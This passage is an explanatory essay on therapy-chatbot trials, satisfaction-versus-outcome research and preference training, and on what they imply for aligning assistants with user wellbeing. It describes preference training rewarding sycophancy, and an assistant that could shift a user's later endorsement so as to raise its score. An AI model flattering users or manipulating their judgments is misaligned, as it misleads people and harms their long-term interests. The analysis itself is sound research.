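# What evidence on therapy chatbots implies for aligning AI assistants with user wellbeing

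## Therapy chatbots, general-purpose assistants and how they are trained

A therapy chatbot is a conversational program built or marketed to treat or relieve mental-health problems. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles whatever users bring to it, from tax questions and computer code to distress, relationship troubles and hard decisions. Researchers have tested therapy chatbots in clinical trials since at least 2017. Companies train general-purpose assistants on different evidence, much of it people's ratings of single responses. Whether the trials should change that training is a question of alignment, which means making an AI system's behavior serve what people need from it. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes over time, which can differ from how the person feels during a conversation.

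Older therapy chatbots follow rules. Developers write every message in advance and arrange the messages in a decision tree, where the user's answer selects the next branch. In *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program*, Foran, Kubb and colleagues (2024) tested one such chatbot, Zenny, on WhatsApp users. Zenny has 40 modules on topics such as relaxation, goal setting and relationships. A clinician can read everything such a program might send, but the program cannot help with a problem its developers did not foresee.

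Generative therapy chatbots run on a large language model, software that composes each reply from patterns learned from a huge body of text. Developers adapt the model with further training on therapeutic dialogues, written instructions, or both. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial of a chatbot named Therabot, described the trade-off in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025): "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial with 160 people that compared a rule-based version of the chatbot Woebot with a version that had generative elements, to isolate what the language model adds.

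General-purpose assistants are generative too, but nobody designed them around a course of treatment. They have no intake interview or planned sessions, and a conversation about a divorce may come right after one about a cover letter.

### How many people use them for support

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

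Surveys of younger people give higher figures. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share (19.8%) had received counseling from a professional. Nearly two-thirds of the chatbot users had told nobody, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of the guidance.

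*One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had used a chatbot for mental-health support and 27% had done so in the past month. The recent users were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. This kind of survey cannot show whether distress leads people to chatbots or chatbots add to distress, but either way the people who seek support from them are, on average, worse off than their peers. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) similarly reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half among those in severe psychological distress.

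Much of the spread between 10% and 34% comes from differences in age, wording and denominator. Pew, RAND and HealthDay name general-purpose assistants and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, so these figures don't show how many people use therapy chatbots. The only figure for that market is a rough count of products. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, cites industry estimates of more than 100. Human oversight varies among them. Talkspace says that therapists oversee its chatbot and can direct a user in crisis to an emergency room, while Lyra Health offers its chatbot only to people already in therapy on its platform. As of June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration regulated none of these tools.

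### Preference training

After its first training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. One of the main ways developers then adjust it is preference training, which makes the model give more of the responses that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate higher.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same message. Suppose a user writes that her sister forgot her birthday and that she wants to break off contact, and the model produces two replies. Reply A tells her that she deserves better and offers to draft the message. Reply B tells her that the hurt makes sense and asks whether the sister has done this before. A human rater, usually a contractor and sometimes the user herself, reads both and picks one. Developers collect many such choices on all kinds of subjects.

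They then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Given a conversation and a reply, it computes a single number, the reward, written r. A common formula links rewards to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

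In the final step, optimization, the assistant generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because strong optimization can produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the rated pairs of replies, and some have another language model rate replies according to written principles.

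Raters judge replies before anyone can know how those replies affect the user's wellbeing. A rater sees the conversation so far and two possible next turns, but not whether the woman sent the message, whether she and her sister made up, or how she was sleeping a month later. Developers can ask raters to weigh a user's longer-term interest, and a careful rater may well pick reply B, but that choice is a guess about the outcome. A user who presses a thumbs-up button knows her own life better than any contractor does, but she too presses it during the conversation. The reward is therefore a proxy, a quantity that developers measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to observe. Where the replies people like differ from those that help them, optimization favors the ones they like. Sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the evidence does not justify, is the best-known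 result.

### Symptom scales, effect sizes and control groups

Clinical researchers take measurements on two or more dates, mostly with short questionnaires. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) uses three of the most common. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, for a total of 0 to 21. Higher totals on these two mean more symptoms, while a higher total on the WHO-5 means greater wellbeing. The WHO-5 has five positive statements, such as "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me". Its raw total goes up to 25, and many researchers multiply it by four.

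Researchers compare results across scales using an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By a loose convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A negative d on the PHQ-9 means less depression.

The meaning of an effect size depends on which two averages it compares. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a model trained for mental health and found that their depression had fallen after ten weeks (d = 0.93). This figure compares users' scores with their own scores at the start. People tend to enroll in a study when they feel bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later without any chatbot. The paper, which lists the company Slingshot AI among its affiliations, has no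 control group, so it cannot separate that improvement from the chatbot's effect. The average also conceals that 57.2% of participants followed a "non-responding" course.

A waitlist control group fills in the same questionnaires as the chatbot group but receives the chatbot only after the study. An active control group does something else during the study, such as reading self-help pages, talking to a different chatbot or attending group therapy.

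### What the trials establish

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, published by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues in NEJM AI in March 2025, reports the best-known test of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 US adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the app and put 104 on a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it unprompted for another four. Users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it.

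National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a digest for clinicians, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 on the waitlist. By eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The estimated benefit of having Therabot is therefore 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Dividing the 3.5 by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1, gives a d of roughly 0.6, though effect sizes from a trial's full statistical model can be higher or lower than this simple calculation. For anxiety, the paper's own d was 0.84 at four weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.30, so the data fit anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

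The most widely repeated figure was the 51% average fall in depressive symptoms that Dartmouth announced. It describes only the chatbot's users, but people on the waitlist also improved, by a little over half as much as the users did over eight weeks.

Throughout the trial, staff checked Therabot's responses after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad response, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human monitoring, and Heinz said afterwards that no generative system was ready to operate on its own in mental health.

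*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with healthier people. In the fall of 2024, the trial randomized 486 students at three US campuses to either a waitlist or six weeks with Flourish, an app in which a generative chatbot named Sunnie suggests exercises and encourages contact with other people. App users reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group (d = 0.33 at week six) and did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad index of flourishing. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The gains are fragile, because a strict correction for the eleven outcomes in the main results would require p-values below about .005, and the smallest for a difference in trend between the groups is .013. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares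 in it.

A waitlist comparison accounts for natural recovery, but it cannot show that the content of the conversations caused the improvement. People with a new app also get daily prompts, a reason to notice their moods, a feeling of support and the expectation of getting better, while people on a waitlist know they are getting none of these. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for Flourish. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) expect the problem to be worse with language models than with older apps, because fluent and seemingly empathic replies raise both engagement and expectations. They add that a control can also mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a real effect if it contains helpful elements of its own.

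The advantage of chatbots mostly shrinks or disappears when they are compared with active controls. Foran and colleagues gave 1,345 adults either the chatbot Zenny or links to good self-help pages. WHO-5 wellbeing scores rose in both groups (d = 0.26 for the chatbot and 0.24 for the links), and the groups did not differ significantly. In a three-week pilot with 147 adults, Kuta and colleagues compared a generative therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and with no intervention. Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 depression scores relative to no intervention (d = −0.47 and −0.44) and neither did better than the other, though a pilot this small could easily miss a modest difference. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, shows that chatbots reduced depression by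 about 0.41 standard deviations compared with inactive or low-intensity controls. Only two comparisons were with other conversational programs, and they showed no reliable benefit, with a very wide margin of error.

By contrast, ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes a large trial in which 995 distressed university students received a conversational AI program, group therapy or a place on a waitlist. At 12 weeks, the AI group's anxiety had fallen 2.17 points further than the therapy group's and 2.15 points further than the waitlist group's. Group therapy therefore seems to have reduced anxiety no more than waiting did in this trial, so outperforming it on that measure is less impressive than it sounds.

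Some trials find no benefit even when the comparison group gets very little help. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports that when British researchers offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for therapy on the National Health Service, depression changed about equally with and without it. However, the researchers randomized only 76 people and lost 30 of them. Overall, therapy chatbots probably relieve depressive symptoms somewhat over a few weeks, compared with doing nothing. The evidence on anxiety is mixed, and it is still unclear whether a chatbot built for therapy does more than some other engaging activity.

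A developer who wants to know whether an assistant is good for people can also get different answers from a symptom scale and a wellbeing scale. Flourish users gained in positive feelings, but their depression scores did not change. In Kuta's trial, depression scores (PHQ-9) fell, but wellbeing scores (WHO-5) did not rise significantly.

### From therapy to general-purpose assistants

Therapy clients may prefer things that don't help them, such as reassurance or an hour of agreeable talk that changes nothing. Users of AI assistants may do the same, and preference training optimizes the assistant for what they prefer. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades measuring what clients like and, separately, whether they get better. Their findings may therefore help developers decide how to train and test assistants, and perhaps suggest that users' later wellbeing should count in the evaluation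 or the reward.

One weakness in the inference is that a therapist works under conditions that an assistant lacks. A diagnosis gives the therapist some idea of what improvement would look like and which risks to watch for. A treatment contract, the agreement between therapist and client about goals and methods, gives the therapist permission to ask unwelcome questions, which someone who wanted help with an email has not given. A supervisor can catch the therapist's mistakes. Therabot's trial had rough equivalents of these conditions. The researchers screened participants for particular conditions, the participants agreed to treatment, and staff intervened 28 times in a group of 106 people. For the participants who talked to ChatGPT, Kuta and colleagues relied on the safeguards already in the product, as does nearly everyone who turns to an assistant when distressed.

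## What wellbeing and long-term interest mean, and who decides

The developer of a general-purpose assistant has no diagnosis to work from, so needs a view of what makes a person's life go well. Philosophers have four main accounts of this, and each would give an assistant a different aim.

### Four accounts of wellbeing

The simplest theory of wellbeing is hedonism, which holds that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Pleasure here covers any enjoyable experience, including calm and interest. Because the whole life counts, present pain can be worth it, as for a woman in labor or an athlete training hard, two examples Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*. An assistant designed on this theory would aim for the best balance of feeling over the user's lifetime, which may require an uncomfortable conversation today. The philosopher Robert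 Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that gives people the experience of a wonderful life while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they care about what really happens to them as well as how they feel. A chatbot that makes a lonely person feel befriended raises a milder form of the same doubt about whether feeling good is enough.

On desire accounts, wellbeing is getting what one wants. People want some things only because they have their facts wrong, so many defenders of these accounts count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. An assistant designed on this view would help users get what they want and correct any false beliefs behind those desires.

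Objective-list accounts hold that some things, usually including friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. An assistant following such an account might encourage an isolated user to call a friend even if she would rather keep chatting. But somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

The last account comes from Aristotle, who thought living well meant making good use of human capacities such as reasoning, courage and care for others. On this account, an assistant would aim to help a user run her own life better, which would sometimes mean leaving things for her to do herself.

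Anderson and colleagues do not commit to any of these accounts. They define wellbeing as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, beyond improving a passing mood. This definition is enough to criticize an assistant that only pleases people, but a developer who wants to measure wellbeing has to pick a questionnaire, and each questionnaire is closer to some accounts than to others. The WHO-5 mostly covers how people have felt. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives by their own standards. The PERMA Profiler scores relationships, meaning and accomplishment separately from positive emotion, which brings it close to an objective list. Anderson and colleagues suggest the last two for studies of assistants.

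None of the four accounts equates wellbeing with the absence of symptoms. A man can score zero on a depression scale and be bored and friendless. A woman nursing her dying father may sleep badly and feel low but still think the time is well spent. This is one reason the trials of Flourish and of Kuta's chatbot could find a change on one kind of scale but not the other. Symptom scales also have little room to show a benefit for users who have no disorder, including many people who ask an assistant about a job or a marriage.

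### A resignation at eleven at night

Suppose a man tells an assistant late one evening that he has had enough of his job and plans to resign in the morning. He has no other offer and wants encouragement. If he gets it, he will be calmer and will sleep, but in a year he might regret resigning.

His present preference is to hear that he is right. His long-term interest is whatever would make his life go best from now on. The two may coincide, since he may well be right to leave. Long-term interest also includes tonight, so a night's sleep counts, though much less than a year's income.

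A hedonist would weigh the calm and the relief of leaving against the months of worry about money. Anderson and colleagues point out that people get used to changes, so the relief may fade, but so may the distress of living on less. Neither the man nor the assistant can confidently predict how these will balance out. On a desire account, the difficulty is that his desires conflict. He wants encouragement and to be rid of his manager, but he also wants to pay the rent, and he might not want encouragement at all if he knew how long people in his field take to find work.

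With an objective list, the assistant would know to ask whether the job is ruining his health, or whether it is where all his friends are. On the Aristotelian account, it matters most that he decides well, which means working out whether the job is bad or he has just had a bad week. Encouragement could still be the right reply if he has thought about leaving for two years and lacks only the courage.

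The accounts agree on much of what the assistant should do tonight. It should recognize that he is exhausted, find out what he would live on, and mention that he can send the letter another day. But if he answers that he knows he will be poorer and lonelier and wants to go anyway, a desire account favors helping him without further argument, while someone working from an objective list could still think he is making a mistake.

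### Would he later be glad of it?

A developer could try to avoid choosing among the accounts by letting the user judge each reply later. Under this criterion, hindsight endorsement, a reply was good if the user is later glad of it. This is attractive because users apply their own standards, knowing the consequences, and developers can measure the result with a follow-up question. Anderson and colleagues include reduced regret among the outcomes that matter and suggest opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation.

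The answer depends on when the man is asked and how the question is worded. Three months after resigning, with his savings gone, he may wish somebody had stopped him, but three years later, in a better job, he may be glad nobody did. The wording matters because he could regret resigning and still be glad the assistant treated the decision as his.

Luck also affects regret. A man who got excellent advice may run into a hiring freeze, so one person's regret is poor evidence about the quality of the advice. A developer would have to compare groups. As an invented example, suppose users are randomly assigned to get either encouragement or questions, and a year later 70% of the encouragement group and 80% of the questions group are glad they had the conversation. Questions did better on this criterion, even though a fifth of the users who got them were not glad.

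Even then, each user has lived only one of the two possible years. People tend to make peace with choices they cannot undo, so the man may be equally glad whether he leaves or stays. He would then approve of whichever reply he had received, and his later judgment would not help in choosing between them.

A deeper problem is that an assistant can change what the user later endorses. If the man talks to it every evening for a year, it can keep telling him that leaving took courage and that his old colleagues held him back. By the time the survey arrives, he may be glad he left, even though he is poorer, lonelier and still out of work. His answer depends both on how his life has gone and on the standards and memories he uses to judge it, so training that rewards the answer would reward a change in either. Conversation can probably change his opinion of his decision more easily than it can find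 him a job. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever raised the score. Influence on this scale is plausible, since Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice and their wellbeing did not improve.

A developer could guard against this by using the standards the man held before the first conversation, but that would also rule out good changes. A client who learns in therapy that she doesn't have to please her father has changed her standards, and she is right to be glad. The difference seems to be how the change came about. One test is whether the person would still welcome the change after seeing exactly what the assistant did to produce it. Developers can also look at facts that don't depend on the person's opinion, such as income or how often they see friends. Hindsight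 endorsement is therefore safer as a check than as a target. If many users regret what an assistant encouraged, something has probably gone wrong, but if most are glad, the assistant may have served them well or may only have persuaded them.

### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. The case against training assistants for wellbeing on this ground has four premises:

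1. Competent adults have the right to run their own lives, including the right to make decisions they will regret.
2. A developer that trains an assistant for wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is, although reasonable people disagree about it.
3. The assistant will then sometimes give users something other than what they asked for, because the developer's idea of wellbeing favors it.
4. Doing this to adults who have not agreed to it puts the developer's judgement in place of their own.

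The conclusion is that developers should not train assistants for wellbeing without the users' agreement.

Most people would accept that adults have the right to make decisions they may regret, at least outside a crisis. A developer who trains an assistant for user wellbeing has to take a view of what wellbeing is, but so does a developer who uses ordinary preference training. As Anderson and colleagues stress, rewarding whatever raters approve of already settles whose judgement counts and over what period. The objection that developers must take a view of wellbeing therefore doesn't show that preference training is a neutral alternative.

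Much depends on what "something other than what they asked for" covers. An assistant that refuses to write the resignation letter, or deliberately writes a weak one, takes an option away from the man. If it writes a good letter and asks what he will live on, he loses only a few seconds, and we don't call a friend paternalistic for asking that. But a friend affects one career, and the same slight caution in a popular assistant could keep a great many people in jobs they ought to leave.

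### An opt-in coach

Anderson and colleagues answer the objection mainly through consent. They propose that providers offer at least one widely accessible mode that serves long-term wellbeing, and that users choose whether to turn it on. Immediate approval would remain the objective for work such as coding and summarizing. Users of the new mode would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user says, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. The paper argues that nearly everyone now gets a compliant concierge, including people whose questions call for a different role.

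A concierge would write the man's resignation letter. A collaborator would go through his savings, notice period and prospects with him. A coach might remind him that in March he resolved not to leave without another offer, and ask what has changed.

When the assistant pushes back, it should give a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence, without moralizing. The user can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. Pushback should range from a nudge to a challenge and, where the stakes are higher, a suggestion of outside help. Providers would disclose what each mode optimizes for. The paper also makes proposals for training, on the expectation that an interface alone will fail if the underlying model still learns to seek approval.

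A user who asks for a coach has little reason to complain when it challenges him, but his consent doesn't cover other users. People who badly want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a mode that withholds it, and they would stay with the default, which keeps its old objective. Anderson and colleagues also concede that an opt-in design does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing still steer users, and they want those choices audited too. For example, a company that labels one mode a "coach" and another a "yes-man" is partly choosing for its customers.

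The right to override creates another difficulty. The man may have picked the coach in March for nights like this one. If he can dismiss it with a tap, the assistant follows his present preference; otherwise, it enforces his earlier wishes against him. Anderson and colleagues side with the person in the conversation. That seems right for an adult choosing a job, but it limits how much a coach can achieve. The paper reports no trial of such a mode, so it leaves open how many people would choose a coach and whether they would fare better with one.

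### What developers say they aim at

Developers have published similar aims for the default assistant. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) described success as users getting done what they came to do, and played down time spent and clicks. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, and in the post it promised to measure long-term usefulness better. The post also says that if a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with her but leave the answer to her, which is roughly the collaborator's role. OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness, although people who cannot stop using a product also return to it.

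In October 2025, OpenAI made support for users' real-world relationships an explicit goal in the Model Spec, its public document on how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also makes an argument similar to the paternalism objection, that OpenAI would be deciding morality for everyone if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. The Spec therefore has a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users can override.

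*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2026, which is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, is close to the Aristotelian aim.

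Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model, when comparing job offers, may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Users can also ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that request from what it thinks they want to hear. Under that rule, a man who wants only one side of the argument has to ask for it, for example by writing "just make the case for leaving", and pleading for agreement is not enough.

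Anthropic, which develops Claude, goes further in naming long-term interest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that guides Claude's training, asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Users keep the right to decide matters within their own lives, so Claude may voice a concern about the resignation but should respect the man's decision. To avoid imposing one company's idea of the good, the document draws on what it calls humanity's accumulated wisdom. People commonly see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for a person's growth as care. This amounts to a short objective list justified by wide agreement.

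Anthropic counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. This depends on what the user would think now, after careful thought, rather than what they will say in a year, so luck and later persuasion matter less. But someone has to guess what the user would think. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the October revision, OpenAI's solution appears to be for the model to check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection.

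These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The stated aims can also conflict. Askell and colleagues want people to leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off, and the man with the resignation letter would feel better off tonight if the assistant cheered him on, even if that did not serve his long-term interest.

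## Session satisfaction and clinical improvement

If the man with the resignation letter had rated his conversation before going to bed, he would probably have scored encouragement higher than questions. That rating measures session satisfaction, which is how a person judges a conversation or therapy session during or just after it. Clinical improvement is a measured fall in symptoms, or a gain in functioning, between two dates. Psychotherapy researchers have long collected both from the same people, and the two are only weakly correlated. There is good evidence that people can like help that does not help them. How often this happens with AI assistants is far less certain, because few researchers have checked on users weeks later.

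### What clients' ratings predict

Many clinics use the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, which includes questions about how far the service met a person's needs and whether they would come back. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022), in *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, compared 338 outpatients' answers at the end of treatment with the change in their depression and anxiety. More satisfied patients tended to have larger falls in symptoms, with a correlation of 0.36. Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items*, used half of the questions with 467 patients at the same clinic. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.46 with improvement in symptoms and 0.53 with how well people were functioning at the end.

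A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which for symptoms is 13% in the earlier sample and 21% in the later one. If two patients were picked at random, the more satisfied one would also have improved more about 62% of the time with a correlation of 0.36 and 65% with 0.46, compared with 50% if there were no relation. These percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve.

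Even these figures may overstate how informative satisfaction is. Each patient filled in both questionnaires at the end of treatment, so a good week could raise both scores. One satisfaction question, about whether the service helped the person deal with their problems, also partly measures the outcome. Patients who never completed the final questionnaires are missing from the data, though their absence could have shifted the correlation either way.

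*Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement* (Lambert, Salzer and Bickman, 1998), however, drew on several informants and found no relation between satisfaction and improvement. The study measured symptoms and functioning in 199 adolescents before and after treatment. Parents' judgments of whether their child had improved also matched satisfaction more closely than they matched the measured change. Asking people whether something helped is therefore not a reliable way to measure improvement. The same limitation applies to RAND's finding that 92% of young chatbot users considered the advice helpful, since it rests on much the same question.

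People's ratings of different parts of a service tend to move together. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) combined 18 studies in which clients rated how well their therapist handled cultural differences. Those ratings correlated at 0.75 with measures of the therapy process, such as satisfaction and the working relationship, but only at 0.29 with outcome. A client who likes a therapist probably rates most things about the therapist highly.

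Researchers have studied the therapeutic alliance more closely than satisfaction. The alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and methods. A client can have a strong alliance and still dislike a particular session. In a 2018 synthesis of 295 results, Christoph Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy, which means that alliance accounts for roughly 8% of the differences in outcome. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) reports a share of 5% for alliance measured early in treatment.

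That finding is consistent, but it leaves more than nine-tenths of the differences in outcome unexplained, and it does not show that a better alliance causes improvement. A client who feels better after two sessions may warm to the therapist as a result. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, describe a further dispute over whether the alliance merely reflects what clients were like before treatment or other things that happen during it.

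All of these correlations are also limited as evidence about preference training because they compare more and less satisfied people, while preference training compares two replies to the same person. Satisfied clients could improve more on average even if each client preferred the less useful of two replies. To test this, researchers would have to randomly vary the help clients receive and measure both satisfaction and improvement.

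### Two programs that people valued

In the early 1990s the US Army paid $80 million for a mental health program for the children of military families around Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The program joined the available services into one system and gave families case managers to help them use it. Leonard Bickman led an independent evaluation that compared these children with children at sites offering ordinary services. In *A continuum of care* (1996), he reported that the program had produced no better clinical results.

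In their 1997 commentary *More of What?*, Weisz, Han and Valeri note that Fort Bragg parents gave significantly higher ratings than comparison parents on all nine questions about outpatient treatment. Their children showed no such advantage on standard measures of symptoms and functioning, and a slightly larger share of the comparison children improved by more than measurement error could explain.

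A simple before-and-after study would also have been misleading. The Fort Bragg children improved markedly in the first six months and further by the end of a year, but so did the children in the comparison group. Without that group, the evaluators would have seen very satisfied parents and recovering children, and would have had good reason to recommend the program elsewhere.

The Fort Bragg case establishes that people can clearly prefer one service to another that works just as well. A rater choosing between two replies is in a similar position. The case does not prove that parents liked a useless treatment. Weisz and colleagues suspect that the individual therapies were weak, since nobody appears to have chosen them for their record in trials, but they acknowledge that therapy could have worked well at all the sites. No group of children went untreated. The evaluation also did not randomly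 assign families to the program, and it recorded little of what therapists did. The parents may also have been right about the things they could see, such as how easy it was to get an appointment.

An older program in Massachusetts, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, did leave half of its participants untreated. Beginning in 1939, it matched 506 boys in pairs and randomly assigned a counselor to one boy in each pair. Counselors visited the families for about five years on average and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men about thirty years after the program ended and published the results in 1978. About two-thirds of the men who had had a counselor said the program had helped them. But the treated group was no less likely to have committed crimes than the untreated group, and it did worse on several measures, including repeat offending,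 stress-related illness and early death.

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of the unfavorable differences may be due to chance, but her finding of no benefit is firmer. The men's gratitude also shows the limits of relying on people's approval in hindsight, since even after thirty years none of them could know how he would have turned out without a counselor.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

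The best experimental evidence on general-purpose assistants comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model's instructions varied across these eight in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific actions, and included the participant's personal details, with one group for each combination. The ninth, a control group, talked about hobbies or interests.

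Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered a follow-up. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobbies group, which also received suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People did not seem to become more careful when more was at stake, since over 60% still followed high-stakes advice or advice about a very serious problem.

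The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on topics including mood, sleep, anxiety and social life, into a single score. Just after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobbies group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so this is a small difference. By the follow-up it had shrunk to −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), indistinguishable from zero. Participants whose personal details the model had access to did slightly better than those who got impersonal advice, but no better than the hobbies group.

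The researchers also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their wellbeing had risen more. In the hobbies group, people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same one-point difference and gained at least as much wellbeing. Following almost any suggestion may do people good, or people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better. Either way, participants' own sense of having been helped did not distinguish advice on a serious problem from a conversation about hobbies.

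The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which goes further than the design allows. The control group had a pleasant conversation with the same model, and no group went without a conversation, so the trial would have found no difference if both kinds of conversation had helped equally. A single conversation is also a weak test, because even 20 minutes of excellent advice would measurably change few people's sleep or mood three weeks later. The participants came from the general public, many had few problems, and the researchers filtered out the rare harmful reply before anyone saw it, so the trial tells us little about a depressed person who talks to an assistant every night. It does show that many users can follow an assistant's advice without ending up better off than people who talked about something else. Developers should therefore not treat users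 following advice as proof that the advice is good.

### Whether expert raters do better

One possible remedy is to replace users' ratings with those of people who give advice for a living. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked such people to judge replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the most upvoted comment, another popular comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters did not know where the replies came from. They scored each reply on qualities such as clarity, warmth and likely effectiveness, then ranked the four by overall effectiveness and, separately, by long-term benefit.

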